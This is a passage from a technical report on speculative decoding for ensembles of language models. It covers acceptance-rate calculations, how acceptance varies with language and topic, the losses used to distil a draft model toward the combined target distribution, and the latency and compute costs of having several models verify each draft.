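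When the student is not part of the target, its acceptance rate can approach zero on a prompt far from its training data. Including the student in the target's average would guarantee a minimum acceptance rate. With weight λ for the student and 1 − λ for the original aggregate, the distance between student and target shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, so a weight of 0.2 would raise acceptance from 0.8 to 0.84. Fu and colleagues suggest this for a single target model as a way to trade quality for speed while still knowing which distribution the output follows. It is a poor choice for a combination built to limit the influence of an unsafe member, because the output then depends on the student's own probabilities, and someone has to vouch for their safety.

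### Why rates at successive positions do not multiply

If the acceptance rate is 80% at every context, as in the earlier examples, both tokens of a two-token draft are accepted 64% of the time. When the rate varies, an 80% average does not guarantee this figure. The chance of accepting the second token depends on which first token was accepted, and accepted first tokens generally differ from those the student typically drafts.

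*SpecOPD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible first tokens, here called X and Y. The student drafts X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1, while the target gives X 0.1 and Y 0.9. After X, the student's distribution matches the target's exactly, but after Y, no token has nonzero probability under both.

| First token | Drafted | Passes | Second token then passes | Both pass |
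|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The acceptance rate is 0.2 at the first position and averages 0.9 at the second over all the student's drafts. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, but the true probability that both tokens pass is 0.1. X makes up nine tenths of the drafted first tokens but only half of the accepted ones, so the average over drafts greatly overstates how often the second token passes after the first has been accepted.

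The correct calculation multiplies the acceptance probabilities min(1, r/d) of the tokens in each draft before averaging over drafts. Sharma writes the expected number of accepted tokens as the sum of these averages over all lengths up to γ.

Dependence between acceptances can also raise the share of long drafts that are accepted in full. Suppose that α is 0.95 throughout half of the prompts and 0.55 throughout the other half. The mean is 0.75, which would predict that four drafted tokens all pass 32% of the time (0.75⁴). In fact they all pass 81% of the time on the easy prompts and 9% on the hard ones, which averages 45%. When prompts differ this way, the mean acceptance rate therefore underestimates how often long drafts are accepted in full, and it doesn't show how rarely this happens on the hard prompts.

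The position of errors in the draft also matters, because a token is accepted only if all the tokens before it are. If a three-token draft has acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, each conditional on the earlier tokens being accepted, the expected number of accepted tokens is 0.9 + 0.54 + 0.486 ≈ 1.93. Swapping the first two rates lowers it to 1.63, although the mean rate is the same.

### Measured acceptance in other languages

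Unless otherwise noted, the results from here on come from single-model targets. They show which changes hurt a student, but their numbers don't apply to a combined target.

Paudel and colleagues tested thirteen languages, nine of them with little text available for training, on translation from English and on short stories. Besides the Qwen models, they used Llama 3.2, with the 1-billion-parameter model proposing tokens for the 3-billion-parameter one. Acceptance was higher in languages with more training text, and the relation was stronger for translation than for stories. They argue that a sentence has few good translations, so two well-trained models converge on them, while a story can continue in many ways. The languages also differ in word structure and in how closely they are related to other languages, which the researchers name as possible confounders.

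They then distilled the small models on translations generated by the large ones. Acceptance rose on translation in every language but often fell on stories in the same language. Training a student on one task can therefore make it drift from its target on another. Training on general text in each language gave mixed results on both tasks, perhaps because the available collections cover few genres, such as Bible translations or children's stories. Simple tables of word pairs had far lower acceptance rates than the neural students but were less affected by a change of task.

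Other studies found an effect in the same direction. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 62.5% for English and a lower one for Japanese. In a test of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on school mathematics in several languages, acceptance was highest in the languages where the answers were most accurate. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026) used Korean prompts to test a proposing model trained on English data, and the 70-billion-parameter target accepted few of the proposals. An acceptance rate measured in English is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a service used in many languages.

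### Measured acceptance on other topics

Acceptance also depends on the topic, but no topic has a high acceptance rate for every pair of models. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, paired the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 200 prompts. The small model proposed 99,768 tokens in total, arranged in trees of alternative continuations. The type of task predicted acceptance better than a token's depth in the tree did. Chat had the highest acceptance rate and was the only type of task that averaged more than one accepted token per step.

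Chat also had the highest entropy. High entropy is compatible with high acceptance because acceptance depends on how much the student's and target's distributions overlap. The overlap is complete when the distributions are identical, however uncertain both models are, and zero when each model is certain of a different token.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a different order. They counted how many tokens each check added to the text, including the one that comes from the target, so the count runs from 1 to 8 for drafts of seven tokens. These are their results at temperature 1 for two existing proposing models, before any further training:

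| Task | Proposer for an 8-billion-parameter target | Proposer for a 27-billion-parameter target |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Code | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Dialogue | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Recorded terminal sessions | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Terminal sessions were the worst task for one proposer and the second best for the other. Dialogue, the easiest task in Abdellatif's experiment, was the worst for the larger pair. How difficult a task is thus seems to depend more on the pair and its training than on the task itself.

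Fu and colleagues found a similar effect when the target combined several models and those models also proposed the tokens. When the target was an average, their method ran 1.65 times as fast as the plain combination on code and 1.36 times as fast on summaries. They attribute the larger speedup on code to its strict format, which leaves the models less room to differ.

The improvement a student makes by learning from unfamiliar queries also indicates how much a fixed student loses on them. In *Online Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept updating the student on incoming queries using the target's corrections, and its acceptance rate rose by between 0.1 and 0.65. The models were small by current standards, and the gain partly reflects how poorly the students matched the target at the start.

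### A changed target model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation*, measured what happens when developers fine-tune the target but keep the old student. They trained a student for the general model Qwen2.5-7B and used it to propose tokens for versions of that model specialised in mathematics, code and medicine. The table gives the average accepted length over five tests in each field.

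| Target | Old student, T = 0 | Retrained, T = 0 | Old student, T = 1 | Retrained, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.19 | 4.69 | 1.10 | 2.88 |
| Code | 1.75 | 4.59 | 1.31 | 3.86 |
| Medicine | 2.15 | 3.89 | 1.49 | 2.52 |

Lin and colleagues describe this length as the number of accepted draft tokens, but their speed measurements fit better if it also includes the token that the target adds. If it does, the old student contributed almost no accepted tokens on mathematics, where generation at temperature 0 ran at 0.84 times its ordinary speed.

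The changed target explains only part of the difference. The old student had learned from general conversations, while the retrained one had also seen material from the field in question, so the comparison changes both the target and the topic. In a separate comparison on the same school mathematics problems, the old student did well with the general model and much worse with the mathematical one, so changing the target matters even when the topic is fixed. The effect was smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, where the old student still reached 1.79 at temperature 0 and retraining raised this to 4.53.

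With a single target model (k = 1 in the bound for averages), changing the model can change acceptance by up to the full distance between its old and new versions. If the target is a uniform average of three models, the same fine-tuning of one member could change acceptance by at most a third of that distance. The consensus rule does not guarantee a similar limit when its members agree little.

### Long outputs

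Acceptance can also decline within a single answer as the text grows longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports this for EAGLE-3, a widely used type of small model that proposes tokens using the target's internal states, and attributes the decline to training on short sequences. EAGLE-3's accepted length fell to 1.1 tokens after about 20,000 tokens of output, which is too little to save any time.

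*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) tested that explanation with proposing models trained independently of the target, on chains of reasoning 16,000 tokens long. It compared early and late positions within the same problem, so that harder problems with longer answers would not distort the result. Acceptance rose slightly with position. Length alone therefore doesn't cause the decline, and the mismatch between training and use remains the likelier explanation. A student distilled on short answers from a combination of models, whatever rule combines them, would probably have the same problem, because its training would leave out the later positions of a long answer.

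## Training a student to match the combined distribution

Acceptance is high only if the student's distribution d stays close to the aggregate r in the contexts that arise in use. Training for this works as it does with a single large teacher, except that the program also has to combine the members' predictions:

1. Collect contexts, usually prompts with complete answers.
2. Run every member once over each text. One pass gives that member's next-token distribution at every position.
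3. Apply the combination rule at each position to get r.
4. Run the student over the same text, compute a loss that measures how far d is from r, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce it. The members' parameters stay fixed.

Published experiments on training such students appear to have used only single models as teachers. Their results are useful for choosing a training method but not for predicting the acceptance rate for a combined target.

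### Why the program must combine first

It would be simpler to skip step 3 and train the student on one member after another. With forward KL, the usual loss in distillation, the student then learns the plain average, whatever rule the check uses. Let m(x) be the average of the k probabilities that the members give to token x. Then

(1/k) Σ KL(pi‖d) = C − Σ m(x) ln d(x),

where the sum on the left runs over the members, the sum on the right runs over the tokens, and C does not depend on the student. KL(m‖d) contains the same second term, so both losses are lowest at d = m.

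In the running example, the student would learn the average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3). If the check uses the normalised consensus rule with s = 2, the target is (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). A student that had learned the average perfectly would then have 87% of its proposals accepted, and more training on the average could not raise this figure.

Other losses against the separate members don't train the student to match the combined distribution either. Reversing the KL divergence leads to the normalised product, as Narang and colleagues showed for two models. With TV, the loss may not have a unique minimum. The student's distances to the three members add up to 0.8 whether it learns the average or copies p1, and to a slightly worse 0.825 if it learns the normalised median.

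Training on generated text can cause the same problem. If a randomly chosen member generates each training text and the student learns to predict the text's tokens, the student approaches the whole-output average. The student can train on text from any source, as long as it learns to match the probabilities given by r.

The program therefore has to store r or recompute it during training. At two bytes per number, one distribution over 100,000 tokens takes 200 kilobytes, and a million positions take 200 gigabytes. Keeping only the most probable tokens reduces the storage. *AngelSpec* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2026), a training framework from Tencent, saves memory by computing the loss over the target's 10,000 most probable tokens. With several members, the program should shorten the list after combining their distributions, because a token missing from one member's shortened list would get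 probability zero when the program takes the minimum.

Storing all k distributions instead of r takes k times the space, but it lets the developers change the rule without rerunning any member, or replace one member without rerunning the others.

### Two losses and their gradients

Slightly raising the student's logit, or raw score, for token y changes d(y) at the rate d(y)(1 − d(y)) and every other d(x) at the rate −d(x)d(y). Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, and these rates give the push on the logit of y:

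- Forward KL: r(y) − d(y)
- TV: d(y) × (u(y) − b)

Here u(y) is 1 if the student proposes y too rarely, meaning that d(y) < r(y), and 0 otherwise. The number b is the student's total probability for all such tokens. The TV formula follows from writing the distance as the sum of r(x) − d(x) over those tokens. With the normalised consensus target, the running example gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
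| Target, r | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Student, d | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push from forward KL | −0.067 | +0.033 | −0.033 | +0.067 |
| Push from TV | −0.16 | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |

The student's shortfall on D is twice its shortfall on B, so KL divergence pushes D up twice as hard as B. Total variation (TV) distance instead pushes B up three times as hard as D, because its push depends on the student's probability and the sign of the error, but not on the size of the error.

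Suppose the student has learned (0.4, 0.4, 0.199, 0.001) and almost never proposes D. About a sixth of its proposals are rejected because of this. Forward KL still pushes D's logit up by 0.166, but TV pushes it up by only 0.001, so training with TV alone would correct the error very slowly.

Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026), in *LK Losses*, point out that a student with random initial parameters has this problem with nearly every token that matters, because it spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the target concentrates on ten of them, b is 0.0001. By Sharma's formulas, the absolute pushes on all the logits then add up to 2b(1 − b), or 0.0002, for TV. For KL, the sum is twice the distance between d and r, which is almost 2.

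TV has another advantage when the student is too small to match the target everywhere. Forward KL makes the student cover every token that r can produce, even if it then fits the common ones poorly. TV lets the student neglect some tokens if that increases the total overlap. Samarin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several. The best fit under forward KL overlaps with the mixture by 50.2%, and the best fit under TV by 60.2%. An average of members that disagree can also have several peaks, so the choice of loss may matter more for such a target than for a single model.

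The same property matters if the student uses a reduced vocabulary to save time. Forward KL is then infinite unless the program removes the missing tokens from r and rescales the rest, which changes the training target. TV needs no such change, because a token the student can't propose adds nothing to the overlap.

### Starting with KL and ending with TV

Several methods use a loss close to KL while the student is still far from the target and move toward TV later. Samarin and colleagues mix the two:

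λ × KL(r‖d) + (1 − λ) × TV(d, r), with λ = exp(−3α).

The weight λ is 1 when the acceptance rate α is zero and falls to 0.09 when α reaches 0.8. A variant minimises −ln α instead. Its gradient is the total variation (TV) gradient divided by α, so it is larger when the target accepts few proposals.

In tests on six target models with 8 to 685 billion parameters, the mixture raised the average number of tokens added per check by 3.5% to 8.2% over forward KL at temperature 1, but only by 0.5% to 1.8% when the models always chose the most likely token. The smaller gain is unsurprising because 1 − TV is the acceptance rate only for random sampling.

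Sharma, who works at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, replaced the mixture with a single family of losses. TVP, as he calls it, has a power β between 0 and 1:

Dβ(r, d) = (1/β) Σ r(x) × [1 − min(1, d(x)/r(x))^β].

At β = 1 this is TV. As β approaches 0, it becomes the sum of r(x) ln(r(x)/d(x)) over the tokens that the student proposes too rarely, which exceeds KL by at most TV. The gradient weights each of these tokens by r(x)^(1−β) × d(x)^β. For the student that almost never proposes D, D's weight is 0.167 at β = 0, 0.013 at β = 0.5 and 0.001 at β = 1. Sharma raises β steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 80% of training, then keeps it at 1.

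He derives the family from the expected number of accepted tokens in a draft. Directly minimising the shortfall in this number works badly, because early errors make the training signal for later positions very weak. In his tests it gave results 1.9% worse than TV when he continued training an existing student and 9.5% worse when he trained one from scratch. TVP instead adds up the losses at each position, and the sum still gives a lower bound on the expected number of accepted tokens. For example, if the distance is 0.1 in every context and the draft has seven tokens, the bound at β = 1 is 4.2 accepted tokens, and the true expected number is 4.7.

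The table compares the losses in three studies by the average number of tokens added per check, counting the token from the target. Models and tests differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. "LK" refers to the losses of Samarin and colleagues.

| Study and student | Cross-entropy | KL | TV | LK | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarin and colleagues, from scratch | – | 3.86 | 3.01 | 4.01 | – |
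| AngelSpec, existing student | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.03 | 3.95 | 3.96 (LK, then a product of overlaps) |
| Sharma, from scratch | – | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.60 | 4.65 (TVP) |
| Sharma, existing student | 4.08 | 4.14 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.48 (TVP) |

Cross-entropy here means training on the single token that appears in the text instead of on the target's whole distribution. It did worst in Sharma's comparison and second worst in AngelSpec's.

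The studies disagree about TV on its own. Samarin and colleagues found it 22% worse than KL, while Sharma found it 3% better. Both trained from scratch, but with different student designs and training settings, and neither isolated the cause. In AngelSpec, TV failed even though training started from an existing student, probably because that student had been trained to predict only one token ahead and was still far from the target at later draft positions. Liu, Cen and colleagues blame TV's weak gradient. The −ln α variant, which strengthens that gradient when few proposals are accepted, avoided the problem in AngelSpec. Samarin and colleagues avoided it with both this variant and their mixture of KL and TV. In Sharma's test, a fixed mixture of 90% TV and 10% KL reached 4.59, close to the best result.

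TVP beats cross-entropy by 9.8% (last row of the table). The target was Qwen3-8B and the student was DSpark, a small network that drafts seven tokens at a time. Sharma trained it for one epoch on answers that the target had generated with its reasoning mode on, then tested it on nine sets of mathematics, code and chat prompts at temperature 1. Most of the gain comes from TV, which alone beats cross-entropy by 8.1%. The schedule adds another 1.5%, which is well above the variation between repeated runs, but it made little difference to measured speed. With TVP, generation ran 2.94 times as fast as with the target alone, compared with 2.90 times for TV, each with a margin of error of 0.09.

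Sharma also trained DFlash2, another student that drafts whole blocks, from scratch for the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8. With the TVP loss, it reached 3.60 tokens per check, 6.2% and 12.9% more than with two public training recipes that use cross-entropy. The version released by DFlash2's developers still did better, at 3.74, so the choice of loss did not make up for other differences in training. When Sharma continued training the released version, TV did as well as TVP or slightly better.

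For a combined target, his breakdown by entropy may matter more than the overall averages. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the target put almost all its probability on one token, 88% of proposals passed after training with TV and 82% after training with KL. KL had a clear advantage only where the target's entropy was above 2 nats, at about 1% of positions. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of its members' entropies. In the running example, the average has an entropy of 1.31 nats, while the members' entropies average 1.09. A plain average would therefore have more positions where KL does well, and the best balance between KL and TV may differ from the one for a single model.

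vLLM's *Loss Functions*, part of the documentation for a widely used serving program, recommends starting with KL as the best-tested option and using the LK losses to optimise acceptance directly. Both need only r and d, so they apply to a combined target without any change.

### Which contexts to train on

The check keeps the output distribution equal to r, so during use the students' drafts continue text that the aggregate would produce. Such text is the natural training material, but generating it takes a lot of compute because all k members may have to run for every token. Using datasets of human-written answers takes much less compute, but their style can differ from that of the members' output.

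*DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of sources of training text, using models that are small by current standards. In the main tests, a T5 model with 77 million parameters was trained to propose tokens for one with 3 billion. Generation was 10% to 45% faster with the distilled student than with the same student before distillation. Fixed datasets gave the worst results. Text generated by the student worked about as well as text from the target and took much less time to produce. The target still scored every position in the student's text, so the student learned the target's probabilities in contexts it had generated itself.

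Zhou and colleagues prove that training on the student's text also helps on the target's text if the loss becomes small enough. For outputs of length T, if the average TV distance on the student's own text is ε, the acceptance rate on the target's text is at least 1 − Tε. The proof starts with the first token, whose context is the same for both models. If the two distributions are close there, the contexts for the second token are similar too, and so on for later tokens. The proof would also work with r in place of the target's distribution. But the guarantee is weak for long outputs. At 100 tokens, the bound is above zero only if ε is below 0.01.

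In their comparison of losses, no single loss was best in every setting. On school mathematics, forward KL with student-generated text worked best for greedy decoding, while reverse KL with target-generated text worked best for random sampling. TV was not the best in most of the settings they tried. They also found only a weak link between how well a student answered questions and how well it drafted, so a benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing a proposer.

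Generating complete answers with the student and checking them round by round makes training slow, because each round has to wait for the previous one. *SpecOPD*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, removes most of this waiting:

1. It takes existing answers and picks random positions in them.
2. At each position, the current student drafts a short continuation.
3. The target scores all these continuations in parallel and processes the shared text before them only once.
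4. The student learns from the target's distributions along its own drafts, and new drafts follow after every update.

In a test with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, this method processed 16 times as many training tokens per second as an earlier method that generated complete answers. Tokens per check increased more when the student was weaker to begin with. At temperature 1, they rose from 2.44 to 3.33 for a DFlash student of Qwen3-8B, but only from 4.72 to 4.88 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

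Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained the larger model's student on fixed answers from the target, with the same number of updates. The student's acceptance fell below its starting level even though the training loss kept falling. The methods used different amounts of computing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contexts. The drop in acceptance still suggests that developers should measure acceptance during training rather than rely on the loss.

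SpecOPD's approach suits a combined target well because the existing answers can come from any reasonable source, the student generates, and the members only score. Scoring takes k times as much compute as with one target, and r replaces the single target's distribution at every drafted position.

### Training data from the checks

A system that already uses a student produces training data each time it checks the student's drafted tokens. At each of the γ + 1 positions where the program computes r, the context and r form a training example. The only extra work is storing these examples and training the student on them, except when the target is a plain average and the program computes only the probabilities of the drafted tokens. In that case, the program would also have to compute and store the full distributions.

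Even the rejected part of a draft is useful for training. Suppose the student drafts four tokens and the second is rejected. The program deletes the last three, but it has already computed r after each of them. The contexts containing these deleted tokens will not appear in the output, but they come from the student's own drafts, and SpecOPD deliberately generates such contexts.

*Online Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to single targets. The system stores the target's full distributions at the positions where the target corrected the student, then uses them to update the student. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) extends this by combining training and serving in one system that learns continuously from live requests.

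A system that learns from corrections should store the full distributions, not just the replacement tokens. In the running example with the plain average, every replacement is D, so a student trained to predict replacements would always propose D. Training on all the output tokens also avoids this bias, but the full distributions carry more information per position.

Updating the student during service doesn't change the output distribution, provided that the program tests each draft with the probabilities of the student version that produced it. Training on live requests exposes the student to users' private text. Memorizing that text can't change the output probabilities, but unusually fast responses could reveal that the student was trained on similar text.

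### Students that read internal states

The best current students for single targets, such as EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark, read the target's internal states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token), so they are not independent language models. The target has already processed the context, so the student can reuse that work and be very small. The EAGLE-3 students of Samarin and colleagues have a single layer, while their targets have up to 94. DFlash drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass.

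An aggregate has no internal states of its own. Combining happens after each member has computed its probabilities, and the states of different models have different sizes and meanings. For a combined target, the remaining options are untested:

- An independent student reads only the text, like the T5 model in *DistillSpec*. It works with any set of members, and nobody has to redesign it when a member changes. But Samarin and colleagues warn that such students tend to be slow and need either a small pretrained model from the same family or a large amount of training text.
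- A student attached to one member can learn to predict r from that member's states. It has no direct information about what the other members have computed, so it can only learn how they usually differ.
- A student that reads the states of all the members has the most information. EAGLE-3 already merges states from several layers of one model. Merging states from several models would require moving them between machines, and replacing a member would make part of the input meaningless until someone retrained the student.
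- Each member can have its own small student, and the program can apply the combination rule to the students' predictions. Public EAGLE-3 students exist for many open models, so this may need no new training.

Under the plain average, if each student has an acceptance rate of 80% with its own member, the last option guarantees that at least 80% of the combined proposals pass, because the distance between two averages is never larger than the average of the separate distances. The guarantee is weaker under the normalised consensus rule. By the same argument as for replacing a member, the distance is at most the sum of the separate distances divided by sZ. For three students at a distance of 0.2 each, with s = 2 and Z = 0.6, the guaranteed acceptance rate is only 50%. The program also has to run all k students for every drafted token, instead of one student trained on r.

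## Latency and computing cost with several verifying models

The time a student saves depends on how many tokens each round adds to the text and how long a round takes compared with one step of the plain ensemble, which runs every member once per token.

### Tokens per check

Suppose that every drafted token passes with the same probability α, independently of the tokens before it. A round always adds at least one token. It adds a second if the first drafted token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on up to γ + 1. These events have probabilities α, α² and so on, so the expected number of tokens per round is

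1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

Now let one verification by all members be the unit of time. A step of the student takes c, and a whole round takes 1 + cγ. If the members can score γ + 1 positions as quickly as one, the plain ensemble produces one token per unit, and the student speeds this up by the factor

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + cγ)).

Leviathan and colleagues derived this formula for a single target model. It carries over to token-level aggregates because the derivation doesn't depend on how many models run within one unit. With c = 0.05, it gives:

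| α | Tokens per check, γ = 4 | Speed-up, γ = 4 | Positions scored per output token, γ = 4 | Best γ | Speed-up at best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 1.49 | 8 | 3.09 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 4 | 1.92 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 3.03 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 4.00 | 1 | 1.14 |

Drafting gives no speed-up at any length if α is at most c. A draft of γ tokens adds cγ to the time of a round and at most αγ to its expected output, so the output can't grow faster than the time. If α is larger than c, a draft of one token helps, because the speed-up is (1 + α)/(1 + c). Adding another token to a draft of γ tokens increases the speed-up if α^(γ+1) is larger than c times the current speed-up.

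In practice, acceptance is neither constant nor independent. *DIVERSED* (2026) points out that assuming otherwise ignores a token's position in the draft. *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a steep decline in acceptance with position for GLM-4.5-Air, which has a built-in proposer. On science questions, the rate fell from 0.92 for the first drafted token to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third.

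Differences between prompts also matter, because the program spends more of its time on the hard ones. In the earlier example, α is 0.95 on half of the prompts and 0.55 on the other half. With the mean of 0.75, the predicted average is 3.05 tokens per check at γ = 4. If all answers are equally long, the true average is 2.88, and the speed-up is 2.40 instead of 2.54.

### Members side by side or in turn

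If each model in the target has its own hardware, all of them can score the draft at once, and the check takes as long as the slowest one. If they share hardware and run in turn, the check takes the sum of their times. The student's step takes equally long in both cases, so c, the ratio of the student's step time to the check time, is smaller when the models run in turn.

In an example with three equally fast members, a student step takes 5% as long as one member's pass. If the members run in parallel, c is 0.05 and the table applies. If they run one after another, a check takes three times as long, so c drops to 0.0167, and the speed-up with α = 0.8 and γ = 4 is 3.36/1.067 = 3.15.

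When its members run one after another, the plain ensemble needs three passes per token. The student reduces this to the equivalent of 0.95 passes, so three members with a student run at roughly the speed of one member without a student. If a single member also used a student and accepted the same share of its proposals, that member would run 2.80 times as fast as before. The ensemble with a student would then take about 2.7 times as long as the single member with a student.

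A student that generates text alone takes one step per token. If each step takes 5% as long as a member's step, the student would be 20 times as fast as one member and 60 times as fast as three members run one after another. Its text would then follow the student's distribution d instead of the target distribution r.

The 5% figure may be optimistic, because a smaller model is not proportionally faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured c on Nvidia H100 processors with vLLM and found that a step of a 1-billion-parameter proposer took about 12.5% as long as a pass of its 70-billion-parameter target. They estimated 37.5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter proposer and an 8-billion-parameter target. At α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the formula gives speed-ups of 2.24 and 1.34 for these values of c.

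When several members run in turn, a slow student takes up a smaller share of the total time. Three 8-billion-parameter members would lower the second ratio from 37.5% to 12.5% and bring the speed-up back to 2.24. The ensemble can therefore use a larger student than any of its members could alone, and a larger student would probably match r better.

### The work spent on rejected tokens

Speculative sampling reduces latency but increases computation. With γ = 4, every member scores five positions per round. At α = 0.8, a round yields 3.36 tokens on average, so each member does 5/3.36 = 1.49 times as much work per output token as in the plain ensemble. For three members, that is about 4.5 scored positions per output token instead of 3. The small student adds little computation.

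Choosing the draft length for speed alone further increases the computation per output token. At α = 0.8, the fastest draft has eight tokens, and each member of the target scores 2.08 positions per output token. Lengthening the draft from four tokens to eight raises the speed-up only from 2.80 to 3.09.

When the hardware has spare arithmetic capacity, the extra work uses energy but hardly any time. When it has none, a round takes longer and the formula overstates the gain. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, a set of tests from Nvidia, use a version that avoids both assumptions:

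speed-up = tokens per check × (time of an ordinary step / time of a whole round).

If the time of a pass grows in proportion to the number of positions, a pass over five positions takes as long as five ordinary steps and yields at most five tokens, so drafting can't save time. At α = 0.8, generation would run at no more than 0.67 times its ordinary speed.

Something similar can happen even with a single user. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) timed a compressed 7-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp on consumer hardware. An ordinary step took 43 milliseconds, while passes over two, five and seven tokens took 51.0, 164.9 and 218.5 milliseconds. For such short passes, llama.cpp read the model's parameters again for every position. From nine tokens on, it switched to a routine that read them once, and the time dropped to about 141 milliseconds.

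With four drafted tokens, this set-up ran at half its ordinary speed, even though a step of the proposing model took only 8.5 milliseconds. Another program took 42.3 milliseconds for five tokens and 35.2 for one, which is close to what the formula assumes. Anyone combining several models should therefore time each of them on short drafts first. When the models run side by side, one with a slow scoring routine delays every check.

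### Busy servers

The measurements from here through the discussion of long inputs come from single-model targets. The figures don't apply to a combined target, but each model in it has the same limits.

A server that batches requests moves the model's parameters once for the whole batch, so larger batches leave less of the arithmetic capacity that drafting relies on. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested EAGLE, a small proposer attached to the target, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On school mathematics, the speed-up fell from 1.73 for single requests to 1.21 for batches of 128. On chats, it fell from 1.68 for single requests to 1.61 for batches of 32, and with a 70-billion-parameter model it fell from 1.96 to 1.72. Verification took between 42% and 95% of the running time across their tests, and its share was greater for larger models and larger batches.

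*AgentSpec* (2026) found a sharper decline for programs that write code in several rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, EAGLE-3 made generation more than 2.5 times as fast for single requests but slowed it down in batches larger than 32. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found the opposite trend for one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gained more speed from drafting in large batches than in small ones. The batch size at which drafting stops speeding up generation thus depends on the software and the workload as well as the model.

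The small separate models that Abramovich and colleagues tested, with batches of 32 and drafts of three tokens, are the proposers most like an independent student. The last column of the table is tokens per check divided by the speed-up, which approximates the length of a round in ordinary steps.

| Target and proposer | Temperature | Tokens per check | Speed-up | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
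| Llama 3.3 70B, 1B proposer | 0 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1B proposer | 1 | 1.98 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, 0.6B proposer | 0 | 2.43 | 1.17 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, 0.6B proposer | 1 | 2.21 | 1.06 | 2.1 |

The rows for temperature 1 matter most, because a combination built for its output distribution has to draw tokens at random. The gains of 6% and 15% are small, but neither proposer was trained specifically for its target. Better training would raise the number of tokens per check without making each round longer.

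Shorter drafts help under heavy load. For GPT-OSS 120B, Abramovich and colleagues found that drafts of three tokens were best in small batches and drafts of one token in large ones. In *AngelSpec*, by Liu, Cen and colleagues, the serving program decides how much of each draft to check. It estimates which drafts are likely to pass, measures how long checking takes under the current load, and gives the available capacity to the tokens most likely to pass across all requests. With their latest proposer, Hy3-A21B generated text 1.98 to 2.40 times as fast as with ordinary generation, at 4 to 64 simultaneous requests. With several verifying models, such a program would have to use the checking time of the slowest one, or their combined time if they run in turn.

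Memory also limits the batch, because a server stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished request. Liu, Yu and colleagues calculated that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs 144 kibibytes per token and that adding a 0.6-billion-parameter proposer raises this to 256. By the same figures, an ensemble of three such 8-billion-parameter models needs 432 kibibytes per token, and a student of the proposer's size adds 26%. The student's share of memory is smaller than with a single target model, but the ensemble leaves less room for requests even without a student.

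### Mixture-of-experts members and long inputs

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Abramovich and colleagues consider such models well suited to drafting because they do little arithmetic per token and rarely use up the hardware's capacity, even in large batches. But drafted tokens may use different experts, and the hardware then has to load more of them.

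Suppose that each token uses 8 of 128 experts, and that the experts are chosen independently for each token. A pass over five tokens then needs about 35 different experts, more than four times the 8 used in an ordinary step. Real tokens from the same passage probably share more experts. In a large batch, other requests already use most of the experts, so a draft adds few new ones. The assumption that short drafts take no extra time is therefore least reliable for mixture-of-experts members that serve one request at a time.

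Measurements for mixture-of-experts targets are mixed. Qwen3 235B has the smallest gains in the table. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale*, the speed-up for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, fell as the batch grew. The gains for Hy3-A21B show that a good proposer can still speed up such targets at moderate load.

Long inputs have two opposite effects on speed. For each new token, the model has to read the stored results for the whole context. When the context is long, this reading takes most of the time even in large batches, so the hardware again has spare arithmetic capacity. But the target may accept fewer of the proposed tokens. Abramovich and colleagues trained EAGLE-3 proposers for GPT-OSS 120B on sequences of up to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The number of tokens per check dropped quickly once the input was longer than the training sequences.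 Changing how the proposer encodes positions, without retraining, recovered much of the loss for the proposers trained on sequences of up to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens.

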